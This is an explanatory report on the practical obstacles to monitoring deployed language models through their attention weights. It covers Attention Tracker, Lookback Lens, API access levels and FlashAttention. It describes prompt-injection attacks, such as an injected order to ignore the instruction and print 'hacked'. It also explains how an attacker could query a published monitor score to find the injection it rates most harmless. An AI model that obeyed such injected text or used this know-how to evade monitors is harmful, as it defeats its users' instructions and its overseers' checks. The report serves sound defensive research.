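# Practical obstacles to monitoring deployed language models through their attention weights

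## What an attention-based monitor reads and how it decides

An attention-based monitor is a program that supervises a large language model by reading its attention weights while it runs. These weights record how heavily the model draws on each earlier piece of a text when it processes the current piece. They are different from the model's learned parameters, which are also called weights. The monitor condenses the attention weights into a single statistic and raises an alarm when that statistic crosses a threshold. Researchers have built such monitors mainly to detect answers that the supplied documents do not support and to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or an email and the model follows them instead of the user's.

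An attention-based monitor takes less computation than having a second language model judge every prompt and answer, because the target model, meaning the deployed model under supervision, already computes its attention. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) considers the computation for a second model prohibitive when monitoring an answer that is still being written. Most of the research on attention-based monitors, however, used small open models in research code, where anyone can inspect any number at any step. Deployed services differ, and explaining why requires knowing exactly what the monitor reads.

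### Tokens, heads and attention weights

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and a token's vector between two layers is called its hidden state. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and they are the only part of the layer that carries information from one token to another. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design, the transformer, with eight heads per layer. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) timed several monitors on Qwen3-8B, a small open model with 36 layers of 32 heads, or 1,152 heads in all.

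A head multiplies each token's hidden state by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To process the current token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token so far, the current one included, and divides each product by √d, where d is the length of the query. The results are the attention scores. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum, so that every weight lies between 0 and 1 and all of them add up to 1. Last, the head adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation reads

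softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights. A single score therefore means little without the others in its row, so monitors use weights. Dividing the scores by √d keeps them in a sensible range. If the components of a query and a key vary independently with variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Without this division, softmax would put nearly all the weight on one token when d is large, which Vaswani and colleagues suspected would stall training. In models that generate text, a token may not attend to later tokens, so the model sets their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

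The literature uses these terms loosely. Some papers, including one of the two founding papers below, call the output of softmax an "attention score". Volodichev and colleagues keep the terms separate, and the difference matters when someone needs to know which of the two a piece of software stores.

A head's attention matrix contains all its attention weights for one text, with one row per token. For a text of 1,000 tokens, that is about half a million weights per head, or about 577 million across all the heads of Qwen3-8B. A row of attention weights records only where the head took its information from, whereas a hidden state holds what the model has computed about a token so far. Monitors that read hidden states are called activation probes, and they are the main alternative to attention-based monitors. They are small classifiers, often just a weighted sum.

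### Prefill, decode and the key-value cache

A model answers a request in two phases. In prefill it reads the prompt, processing its tokens in parallel. In decode it writes the answer one token at a time, and each new token goes back in as the input of the next step. Every decode step needs the keys and values of all the tokens before it. Recomputing them each time would be wasteful, so the serving software keeps them in memory, in the key-value cache. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give the size of this cache for one request as

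2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number

The formula includes a factor of 2 because keys and values take up equal space. A model can have fewer key-value heads than attention heads, since several attention heads may share one set of keys and values. For a model in the 70-billion-parameter class with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and two bytes per number, the formula gives 320 KiB per token, or about 40 GiB for a 128K-token prompt.

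The cache does not store attention weights or queries. A head uses each row of weights once, to mix the values, so a monitor has to copy the row at that moment or recompute it from the query and the keys. Which rows it needs depends on its purpose. A monitor for prompt injection can use a single row per head, taken at the end of prefill, while a monitor for unsupported answers needs a new row from each head at every decode step.

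### The focus score and Attention Tracker

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) built the first kind in *Attention Tracker*. They studied prompts that combine an instruction ("Analyze the attitude of the following sentence") with external data, in which an attacker may have written something like an order to ignore the instruction and print "hacked". They looked at the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its first word of output. In certain heads, that token attends strongly to the original instruction when the data are clean, but its attention shifts to the injected instruction when the data contain one. Hung and colleagues call this the distraction effect and report that it is stronger for attacks with higher success rates.

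The focus score measures the effect as the attention on the instruction divided by the total attention on the instruction and the data. Suppose a head puts 0.30 of its attention on the instruction, 0.10 on the data, and the remaining 0.60 on formatting and similar tokens. The focus score is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. If the data contains an injected instruction, the same head might put 0.12 on the original instruction and 0.28 on the data, which lowers the score to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.28) = 0.30.

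The formula that Hung and colleagues printed has no denominator. It gives only the attention on the instruction, which in the example is 0.30 for the clean prompt and 0.12 under attack. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, noticed that the public code computes the ratio instead, and they use the ratio in their own tests. The two measures can give different results. If the head put 0.80 of its attention on formatting tokens instead of 0.60, a clean prompt might leave 0.15 for the instruction and 0.05 for the data. The printed formula would then give 0.15, close to the 0.12 under attack, while the ratio would stay at 0.75.

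Most heads show no distraction effect, so Attention Tracker selects the ones that do. Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and put an instruction, "Say" plus a random word, before each one. They then made an attacked copy of each prompt by appending a crude order to ignore the previous instruction. For every head, they computed the mean and standard deviation of its attention to the instruction on the clean prompts and on the attacked ones. A head qualifies if its clean mean minus k standard deviations exceeds its attacked mean plus k standard deviations, with k = 4 by default. For example, a head with a clean mean of 0.60, an attacked mean of 0.20 and standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04 passes, because 0.48 exceeds 0.36. If both standard deviations were 0.06, it would fail, because 0.36 is less than 0.44.

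The rule selects only about 0.3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B, or roughly three out of 1,024. The monitor takes the unweighted average of the chosen heads' focus scores and flags the prompt if the average is below a threshold. Hung and colleagues call the method training-free. Kawasaki and Lee object, fairly, that the 30 sentence pairs are in effect a training set, since they determine which heads the monitor uses.

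### The lookback ratio and Lookback Lens

*Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor for unsupported answers. It is based on the guess that a model that strays from its documents is attending too little to them and too much to its own output. For each attention head, the monitor computes a lookback ratio, which is the head's mean weight on prompt tokens divided by the sum of that mean and its mean weight on generated tokens.

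Suppose that four prompt tokens share 0.6 of a head's attention and two generated tokens share the other 0.4. The means are 0.6/4 = 0.15 and 0.4/2 = 0.20, and the lookback ratio is 0.15/(0.15 + 0.20) = 0.43. So the ratio falls below one half although the prompt received most of the attention, because the definition compares averages per token. It follows that length matters. With the same 0.6 and 0.4 spread over 1,000 prompt tokens and 100 generated ones, the ratio would be 0.13. (At the first step of an answer there are no generated tokens to average over, and the software needs some convention for that case.)

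Lookback Lens uses the ratios of all the heads rather than a selection, which means 1,024 ratios in the Llama-2-7B chat model that Chuang and colleagues used. It averages each ratio over a stretch of the answer and feeds the averages to a logistic regression. The regression computes a weighted sum, with one learned coefficient per head, and converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. It was trained on the model's own answers to 1,000 summarisation tasks and 2,655 questions with documents attached, in which GPT-4o had marked the unsupported passages. A human check on 70 of the summaries agreed with GPT-4o 97% of the time.

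Some coefficients were positive and others negative, which complicates the original guess. More attention to the prompt went with supported text for some heads, while for others more attention to the model's own output did. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that these latter heads keep the answer consistent with itself. A classifier restricted to the ten heads with the largest coefficients also did clearly worse than one that used all of them, so the signal was widely spread. Attention Tracker instead relies on a handful of equally weighted heads, and includes only those whose attention to the instruction drops during an attack.

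### From a statistic to an alarm

Both monitors produce a score, and someone has to choose the operating threshold, which is the score at which the monitor raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that the monitor flags at that threshold. At a rate of 1%, a service that receives a million harmless requests a day would have 10,000 false alarms.

Research papers usually avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the probability that a random bad case gets a more alarming score than a random harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Suppose three attacked prompts have focus scores of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.65, and four harmless ones have 0.60, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80. The attacked prompt scores lower in eleven of the twelve pairs, so AUROC is 0.92. A threshold of 0.50 catches two of the three attacks with no false alarms. A threshold of 0.68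 catches all three but also flags one of the four harmless prompts. If every score drops by 0.2, as might happen with another model, AUROC is still 0.92, but the threshold of 0.68 now flags every prompt. A high AUROC shows that a good threshold exists for the data at hand, but not where it lies.

Hung and colleagues reported strong early results, with AUROC between 0.97 and 1.00 for five open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on two sets of injected prompts. Much of this performance depended on the choice of heads. On one of the two sets, Llama-3-8B scored 0.82 with all its heads, 0.99 with the default selection, and 0.87 when a stricter rule kept only 0.1% of them. That set contains no instructions, so the researchers added one, and a small Qwen2 model scored between 0.89 and 0.98 when they tried other wordings. All of these prompts were single, flat texts. Kawasaki and Lee later found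 that detection on agent tasks was close to chance for most models.

The results for Lookback Lens are more mixed. It scored 0.85 when trained on question answering and tested on summaries, and 0.82 when the tasks were swapped, about the same as a probe on the hidden states of layer 28. But these tests used passages that GPT-4o had already marked as supported or unsupported. A live monitor doesn't have those marks, so it must slide a window along the answer. With an eight-token window, Lookback Lens fell to 0.66 on the unfamiliar task and the probe fell to 0.58 or 0.59. On the task they were trained on, Lookback Lens scored 0.85 to 0.87 with the same window, and the probe scored 0.95 to 0.97. Attention features therefore seem to have transferred better between tasks, although hidden states seem to have worked better on the training task.

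A detector can work without a settled account of what attention weights mean, as long as the statistic correlates reliably with the failure. That correlation can be measured for a given model and kind of request. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that in recurrent networks, an older design, the weights correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could yield the same prediction. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that whether attention counts as explanation depends on how one defines explanation, and that the experiments had detached the weights from the network that learned to produce them. The question is still contested, according to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026).

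A deployed attention-based monitor needs access to the attention weights, which, as Hung and colleagues concede, usually only the developer can see for closed models. It also needs an efficient way to compute its statistic, because fast inference code such as FlashAttention never writes the attention matrix to main memory. Finally, it needs a threshold and a choice of heads that fit the monitored model.

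## Who can read a model's attention weights, and why hosted services do not return them

Most people who use a large language model send prompts through an application programming interface (API) to a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose machines run the model and send back an answer. The attention weights exist briefly on those machines, and the provider does not return them. Customers therefore cannot use Attention Tracker on such a model, because it needs those weights as input.

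### Levels of access

Every customer has the text of the prompt and the answer. Some services also return token log-probabilities. At each decode step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the log-probability is the natural logarithm of that number (−0.11 for a probability of 0.90, −4.61 for 0.01). Log-probabilities measure the model's confidence in each token, but not which part of the prompt it relied on. That confidence may be just as high when the model follows an injected instruction as when it follows the user.

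Hidden states and attention weights are intermediate results of a model's computation. Someone with a layer's hidden states can compute its attention weights only if they also have that layer's learned query and key matrices. Nobody can reconstruct the hidden states from the attention weights alone. The model's parameters give the most complete access, because anyone who has them can run the model and compute everything else.

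| Kind of access | Customer of a hosted service | Outside auditor | Self-hoster of an open model | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Token log-probabilities | on some models | by agreement | yes | yes |
| Hidden states | no | by agreement | with extra code | with extra code |
| Attention weights | no | by agreement | with extra code | with extra code |
| Parameters | no | by agreement | yes | yes |

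A self-hoster downloads an open model, such as Qwen3-8B, and runs it on their own hardware, but may still need extra software to read its attention weights. Many self-hosters use vLLM, a popular open-source serving program, and Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *vLLM Hook v1* that vLLM currently offers no way to read a model's attention or hidden states. Their free plug-in copies the queries and keys of chosen heads and recomputes the attention weights from them. A provider can do much the same, since it has the parameters and needs only the extra code. An API customer can't install a plug-in on the provider's machines, and an outside auditor has only the access that the provider grants or the law requires.

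### What customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google receive

OpenAI's main interface, the Responses API, lets a customer request extra output by naming it in a field called `include`, but hidden states and attention weights are not among the options listed in OpenAI's *Create a model response*. The listed options are search sources and results, the output of code that the model ran, image addresses, log-probabilities, and an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning.

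The newest models offer less than the list suggests. They reason in a hidden draft before they answer, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how much. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, customers can request log-probabilities only when the reasoning effort is `none`. GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model, and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol do not support that value, so their customers cannot get log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna do support it, but customers must give up reasoning to get log-probabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists text as the model's only output and the embeddings endpoint, which returns a vector for a text, as unsupported.

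Anthropic's *Create a Message* documents each field of the Claude models' response. A customer receives the answer, the reason the model stopped, token counts for billing and some diagnostics about caching. The response has no field for log-probabilities, hidden states or attention weights. Anthropic also runs a compatibility layer for customers who want to try Claude with software written for OpenAI's format. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* explains that this layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves the matching response field empty.

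Google has shared more, though not consistently. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, and wrote that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". That overstates their value, since log-probabilities describe the model's output and not how the model produced it. Google Cloud's documented response format has one field for the log-probabilities and another for their average over the whole answer.

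Google's newer Interactions API has neither option. LossFunctionary asked about this on Google's developer forum in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*. A reply said the omission was "working as intended" because Google had simplified the interface to return a single best answer. Another developer complained in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* that access had been intermittent for almost a year. Services that are withdrawing log-probabilities are unlikely to start returning attention weights.

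### Why providers might withhold attention weights

None of these references explains why providers leave out attention weights. Outsiders have to infer a reason from published engineering work, arithmetic and what providers have said about related decisions.

The simplest explanation for why hosted services do not return attention weights is that they do not store them. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) note in *ORIGAMI* that vLLM and SGLang, another open serving program, both use FlashAttention-style code by default, so neither stores the weights. The large providers do not publish all of their serving code, but they have the same incentive to save memory and time, so they probably do not store the weights either. A provider that wanted to return weights could still do so, either by modifying the code to export every weight above a chosen cutoff, as Blum and colleagues did, or by recomputing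 weights from queries and keys, as the plug-in of Ko and colleagues does.

Size is a more serious obstacle. For one generated token at 8,192 tokens of context, with two bytes per number, the 36 layers of 32 heads in Qwen3-8B yield

36 × 32 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 18,874,368 bytes = 18 MiB

of attention weights, while the token itself is only a few bytes of text. An answer of 1,000 tokens would come with about 19 GiB, since the context grows along with the answer. At 50 tokens per second, the provider would have to send a single customer some 7.5 gigabits per second. If sending a gigabyte cost five cents, the weights for one token would cost about 0.09 cents to transmit. That is roughly 19 times what OpenAI charges for an output token of GPT-6 Astra, at $50 per million.

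The prompt produces even more data. The attention matrices for an 8,192-token prompt take up 72 GiB across all heads, even without the zeros for later tokens. The amount of data per generated token also grows in proportion to the context length. GPT-6 Astra has a context window of 1,050,000 tokens. OpenAI has not published the model's layout, but a model laid out like Qwen3-8B would produce 2.25 GiB of attention weights for each token it generated at that length.

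Size rules out sending the full matrices, but a provider could send a selection of the weights. The weights in a row add up to 1, so at most 100 of them can be 0.01 or larger. If a provider exported only those, and used six bytes for each weight and its position, the 18 MiB would shrink to 675 KiB at most. The cutoff would distort a lookback ratio, because thousands of tiny weights on a long document can add up to a large share. Attention Tracker needs even less data, with one row from each selected head, once per prompt. Ko and colleagues list 41 heads for Granite 3.1 8B, a small IBM model. At 8,192 tokens, their rows come to 656 KiB for the entire request.

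### Secrecy and imitation

A provider may also fear that attention weights would reveal the model's design or help a competitor copy it. For example, a customer who receives one set of weights per layer and head can count the layers and heads.

Researchers had already shown in 2024 that log-probabilities can reveal the length of a model's hidden state. In its last step, a language model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This produces the logits, which softmax turns into probabilities. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers and the vocabulary has five tokens. Each prompt then produces a list of five logits, and every list is a weighted sum of the same two columns of the matrix. Anyone who collects enough lists will find that only two are linearly independent, which shows that the hidden state has two numbers. The same method works for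 real models, which have thousands of numbers in the hidden state and many more tokens in the vocabulary.

Carlini and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this method on OpenAI's API. The API returned only a few log-probabilities per token, but it let customers raise the logit of any token they chose, so the researchers could make each token appear in the output in turn. For less than $20, they recovered the final matrix of two older models, ada and babbage, up to a change of coordinates, and found hidden states of 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated that the hidden state of gpt-3.5-turbo has about 4,096 numbers. After Carlini and colleagues disclosed their attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

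The same counting should work on attention weights. The logarithm of a weight equals its attention score minus a constant shared by all weights in the row, and the score is a scaled dot product of a query and a key. If a head's queries and keys have 128 numbers each, and a table holds the log-weights that 1,000 later tokens give to 1,000 earlier ones, at most 129 of the table's rows can be linearly independent, 128 from the vectors and one from the constants. A customer who received the weights could therefore estimate the head dimension, although rounding them to two bytes would make the estimate less precise. This follows from the formula, but no large provider has offered the data needed to test it.

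It is less clear how much such facts would help a competitor. Developers of open models routinely publish them, and nobody can rebuild a closed model from its layer count. Imitation is the more serious worry. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. The larger model's text is enough for this, but its internals can help. In *MiniLM*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2020) trained small models to reproduce the attention weights in the last layer of a large one.

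By 2026 providers were withholding even some of the text their models generated. OpenAI gives customers the model's reasoning tokens only in encrypted form, for use in later turns of the conversation. Anthropic may return a summary of the reasoning, although it bills for the full length. When OpenAI first hid its models' reasoning, it cited competitive advantage as one of its reasons (*Learning to Reason with LLMs*, 2024). That explanation concerns text, but it is the nearest thing to a stated motive for withholding attention weights. It is reasonable to infer that a company that hides its models' written reasoning from competitors would not give them attention weights.

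Secrecy also disadvantages customers. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that the structure they recovered works as a fingerprint, which lets customers detect when a provider has changed a model but kept its name. Customers who have tuned a monitor's threshold to one version would want to know about such a change.

### The burden of a fixed interface

Maintenance is another likely reason. Customers write software around an API and expect it to keep working, but attention weights are meaningful only for the model that produced them. Ko and colleagues list the heads a monitor uses in a configuration file, as pairs such as layer 6, head 9, and describe the file as model-specific. A customer who worked with raw attention weights would need a new list of heads for each model, and Anthropic's reference lists 18 model names, though some refer to the same model. If Anthropic changed how attention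 works in its next model, it would break all these customers' software at once.

Providers are wary of much smaller commitments. Anthropic warns customers that the wording of its refusal explanations may change, and the reply on Google's forum defended the loss of log-probabilities as a simplification. No provider seems to have made this argument publicly about attention weights, but it fits how they treat other output. This problem is also harder to solve than size, because returning only some of the raw weights reduces the amount of data but leaves it just as tied to one model.

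### Returning one number instead

These objections concern raw weights, but a monitor needs only the statistic, which the provider could compute on its own machines and return. The plug-in of Ko and colleagues already does this for self-hosted models. It captures the query of the last prompt token, recomputes the attention of the 41 listed heads and returns one focus score per prompt, which reduces the 656 KiB to a few bytes. A lookback ratio for every head of Qwen3-8B would take 2.25 KiB per generated token instead of 18 MiB, and the logistic regression would reduce these ratios to a single probability for each stretch of the answer. The number of layers and heads would stay secret, and the provider could choose new heads for each model without changing the interface.

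Providers already return condensed results of this kind. Google Cloud's average log-probability summarizes an entire answer in one number. When Anthropic's classifiers stop an answer, the response can include the policy category that triggered the refusal, "cyber" or "bio", but not what the classifiers computed. Anthropic also reports how many tokens the model spent on reasoning without returning those tokens. But none of the three providers documents a focus score or a lookback ratio, and returning either would involve some practical difficulties.

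Computing a focus score requires knowing which tokens are the user's instruction and which are external data. Message formats separate tool results from user messages, so the provider knows many of these boundaries. But it would not know that a customer had pasted an email into the middle of a prompt unless the customer marked it.

A published score would also help attackers. Anyone with an account could write fifty versions of an injected instruction, look up the score for each and use the one rated most harmless. A provider could slow this search, but not prevent it, by returning only a verdict, which does not show whether a new version came closer to passing.

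Customers would also have to trust the provider's score. They could test the service as a whole by sending prompts with known injections and checking whether the score falls. But if the score stopped working after an update, they could not tell whether the provider had chosen the wrong heads or the new model no longer showed the distraction effect.

### What providers monitor themselves

Providers read their own models' internals. Blum and colleagues cite two examples from 2026. At Google, Kramár and colleagues deployed probes that detect misuse in the public version of Gemini, and found that they needed different probes when the kind of input changed. At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues used production traffic to evaluate a cascade of classifiers that runs its more elaborate probes only on requests that already look suspicious. A cascade can greatly reduce the compute needed. Suppose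 a simple check uses 1 unit of compute per request and a thorough one uses 20. If the simple check sends 5% of requests to the thorough one, the average is 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units per request, a tenth of the compute needed to run the thorough check on everything.

Probes of this kind read hidden states, and a survey by Blum and colleagues suggests why providers would start there. They examined 20 methods that read or change a model's internals while it runs, and grouped them under ten representative ones. Only one of the ten reads attention weights. Attention weights are also the only internal quantity in their design that ordinary serving code does not already write to memory, so an attention-based monitor needs modified code, while a probe can read hidden states that are already there.

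OpenAI states that its systems monitor GPT-6 Astra for misalignment and trigger alerts when necessary. The systems run asynchronously, so they do not delay the model's answers. OpenAI's guide to the model does not specify whether the systems read the model's internals or only text.

Such monitors only partly help customers, because the provider decides what they look for. The refusal categories Anthropic names, for example, concern cyberattacks and biology. A company whose assistant summarises incoming email is more worried about injected instructions and unsupported claims, and would have to detect those from the text alone or with a second model that it runs itself.

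### What auditors can ask for

Outside auditors have a stronger claim than customers to see a model's internals, because their job is to check the provider. Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs can miss serious failures. An auditor with access to parameters, hidden states and gradients can search for harmful prompts far more efficiently, because gradients show which changes to a prompt affect the output most. The auditor can also study the mechanism behind a failure, or train the model further to reveal abilities that ordinary prompts do not.

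To protect trade secrets, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the provider's premises or through a restricted interface, under legal duties of confidentiality, without taking the model away. This arrangement suits an attention-based monitor well, because an auditor could run Attention Tracker's head selection on the provider's machines, test the chosen heads on fresh attacks and publish only the AUROC and the false-alarm rate. Customers would then have an independent check on the monitor, which a score alone does not give them.

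Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to evaluate these models itself or through independent experts. The Commission may request access to a model through an API or other suitable technical means, including source code. The article mentions neither hidden states nor attention weights, though its wording seems broad enough to cover both. The power applies to particular evaluations, for instance when a provider's documents are not enough to determine whether it complies or when the Office is investigating a systemic risk. It does not provide continuous access to a deployed model, so a regulator that obtained attention weights for an evaluation would still depend on the provider for day-to-day monitoring.

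## Why fast inference software does not store attention, and how statistics can still be computed

A company that runs an open model on its own machines doesn't need a provider's permission to read the attention weights, but its inference software usually discards them because storing them would take too much memory and time. But a monitor needs only a statistic computed from the weights, and researchers have found several ways to compute one without storing them.

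### The size of the attention matrix

For a text of N tokens, one head has N × N attention weights, counting the zeros for later tokens, which a plain implementation stores like any other number. At 4,096 tokens and two bytes per weight, the 32 heads in one layer of Qwen3-8B produce

32 × 4,096 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 1,073,741,824 bytes = 1 GiB

of attention weights, and its 36 layers produce 36 GiB. The size grows with the square of the length. A text of 32,768 tokens is eight times as long and needs 64 times the memory, which is 64 GiB per layer and 2,304 GiB in total. Software can discard one layer's matrix before it starts on the next, but a single layer would still fill most of a large graphics processor (GPU). The H100 that Volodichev and colleagues used has 94 GB of main memory, or about 88 GiB, and the model's parameters take up some 15 GiB of it.

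At ordinary sequence lengths, time is a bigger problem than memory. The plain implementation, usually called eager attention, writes the attention scores to the GPU's main memory, reads them back to apply softmax, writes the resulting weights, and reads those back to mix the values (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022, *FlashAttention*). At 4,096 tokens, that makes four transfers of 1 GiB per layer, or 144 GiB for all of Qwen3-8B. The queries, keys, values and output of a layer total only 80 MiB.

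Dao and colleagues worked with the A100, an older GPU that moves at most about 2 TB per second to or from its main memory. Moving those 144 GiB would take about 77 milliseconds. The A100 also has on-chip memory that is roughly ten times faster, but each of its 108 computing units has only 192 KB of it, or about 20 MB in total. A single head's matrix at 4,096 tokens takes up 32 MiB, so it would not fit.

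Decode produces fewer attention weights at a time, since each step adds only one row per head. But fast software uses the same kind of code for decode as for prefill, so it doesn't write these rows to main memory either.

### How FlashAttention computes attention in tiles

FlashAttention produces the same output as eager attention without writing the attention matrix to main memory (materialising it). It cuts the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit into on-chip memory. The scores between one block of queries and one block of keys form a tile. A single GPU program, called a kernel, computes a tile, uses it and moves on to the next. Engineers call this a fused kernel because it combines steps that eager attention performs separately.

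Softmax makes this difficult. It divides each exponential by the sum over the whole row, and at the first tile the kernel has seen only part of the row. FlashAttention therefore carries three things for each row: the largest score so far (the running maximum), a running sum of exponentials, and a running mix of the values. For each tile, the kernel takes these steps:

1. It computes the tile's scores and raises the running maximum if one of them is larger.
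2. If the maximum has risen from m to m′, it multiplies the running sum and the running mix by e^(m − m′), so that both are relative to the new maximum.
3. For each token in the tile, it computes e^(score − m′), adds this to the running sum, and adds the token's value times this number to the running mix.

After the last tile, the kernel divides the mix by the sum. Subtracting the maximum prevents overflow, since the exponential of 100 is already too large for a 32-bit floating-point number. It does not change the result, because softmax depends only on differences between scores.

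Suppose a row has scores of 2 and 0 on two prompt tokens, which form the first tile, and 3 on one generated token, which forms the second. The tokens' values are single numbers, 10, 20 and 30 respectively. The rescaling factor between the tiles is e^(2 − 3) = 0.368.

| Quantity | After the first tile | After the last tile |
|---|---|---|
| Running maximum | 2 | 3 |
| Running sum | 1 + 0.135 = 1.135 | 0.368 × 1.135 + 1 = 1.418 |
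| Running mix of values | 10 + 0.135 × 20 = 12.71 | 0.368 × 12.71 + 30 = 34.67 |
| First prompt token's share of the sum | 0.881 | 0.259 |
| Second prompt token's share of the sum | 0.119 | 0.035 |
| Generated token's share of the sum | not yet seen | 0.705 |

The head's output is 34.67/1.418, or about 24.5. Eager attention would give the same number, because FlashAttention is exact and only changes the order of the arithmetic. Any pattern a monitor was built to detect is still present in the computation.

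The last three rows of the table show why the monitor can't read the weights directly. After the first tile, the first prompt token accounts for 88% of the sum. Its final weight is 0.259, but that can't be known until the kernel has processed the last tile, and by then the kernel has mixed the token's value into the running total and discarded its exponential. The weights can't be recovered from the output either, because a head dimension of 128 gives only 128 numbers per row, far too few to determine thousands of weights.

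The kernel does store one number per row, the log-sum-exp, which is the final maximum plus the logarithm of the final sum. In the example it is 3 + ln 1.418 = 3.349. Dao and colleagues kept these softmax statistics for training, where a second phase needs the attention weights again. Anyone who has the log-sum-exp and can recompute a score can calculate its weight as e^(score − log-sum-exp), which for the first prompt token is e^(2 − 3.349) = 0.259. Storing one 32-bit log-sum-exp per row and head takes 512 KiB for a layer of Qwen3-8B at 4,096 tokens, compared with 1 GiB for the attention weights.

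Recomputing weights can be faster than storing them because arithmetic takes a GPU little time compared with moving data. In a training test with GPT-2 medium, an older language model, FlashAttention performed 13% more arithmetic than the standard method but moved 4.4 GB of data instead of 40.3 GB, and finished in less than a fifth of the time.

An inference program that stored the matrix would give up this advantage for every user, including those who run no monitor. *Attention Backend Feature Support* lists the kernels that vLLM can use. vLLM tries FlashAttention first on Nvidia's Ampere and Hopper GPUs, and a similar library, FlashInfer, first on the newer Blackwell ones. The tables compare the kernels by number format, head size and many other features, but there is no column for returning attention weights. Choosing a different kernel from the list therefore doesn't help someone who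 wants to run a monitor.

### Carrying a statistic through the tiles

A row's weights are unfinished until the last tile, but at any moment each exponential in the row differs from its final weight by the same factor. A sum of some of these exponentials needs the same correction, so the kernel can keep a running sum and correct it once at the end.

Volodichev and colleagues use this to compute the prompt mass, the share of a row's attention that goes to the prompt. In the example, the kernel keeps one more running number, the prompt sum. After the first tile it is 1.135, since both tokens in that tile belong to the prompt. At the second tile the kernel multiplies it by 0.368, which gives 0.418, and adds nothing, because the new token is a generated one. Dividing by the final running sum gives

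0.418 / 1.418 = 0.295

A direct calculation gives the same result. The exponentials of 2, 0 and 3 are 7.389, 1 and 20.086, so the prompt's share is 8.389/28.475, or 0.295.

To compute the lookback ratio, Lookback Lens needs only one number from the row, the total prompt weight of 0.295. The mean weight on the two prompt tokens is 0.295/2 = 0.147, the mean on the single generated token is 1 − 0.295 = 0.705, and the ratio is 0.147/(0.147 + 0.705) = 0.17.

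A focus score would need two such sums, one over the user's instruction and one over the external data. Volodichev and colleagues did not implement this score, but their method could compute it if their kernel started one row earlier. The kernel covers only the rows of the answer, while Attention Tracker uses the row of the last prompt token.

Row entropy looks harder. It measures how widely a row spreads its attention, and its formula, −Σ p log p, contains the logarithm of every final weight p. But that logarithm is simply the token's score minus the log-sum-exp. Since the weights add up to 1, the entropy equals

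log-sum-exp − Σ p × score

so the kernel only has to carry a sum of exponentials multiplied by their scores. In the example this sum is 2 after the first tile and 0.368 × 2 + 3 = 3.736 after the second. Dividing by 1.418 gives 2.635, and the entropy is 3.349 − 2.635 = 0.714, the same as the original formula gives.

The kernel can compute the largest weight in a row without an extra sum. The highest score contributes an exponential of 1, so its weight is 1 divided by the running sum, or 0.705 in the example. The kernel can also compute sums of squared weights if it rescales them by the square of the factor.

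### The four routes of Volodichev and colleagues

Some statistics cannot be computed within the pass. Volodichev and colleagues sort attention statistics into four tiers by how their code computes them. The table applies the tiers to one head processing a 4,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer. The answer's rows contain 500 × 4,000 weights on the prompt and 500 × 501/2 on the answer, for a total of 2,125,250.

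| Route | Extra scores computed | Numbers stored | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated in the pass | none | 500 per statistic | prompt mass, entropy, largest weight |
| Looked up afterwards | 1,500 for three positions per row | 1,500 | weight on the token itself, on the previous token, on the first token |
| Recomputed in a second pass | 2,125,250 | 4,500 | column sums |
| Stored in full | 2,125,250 | 2,125,250 | saved attention maps, measures of the attention graph |

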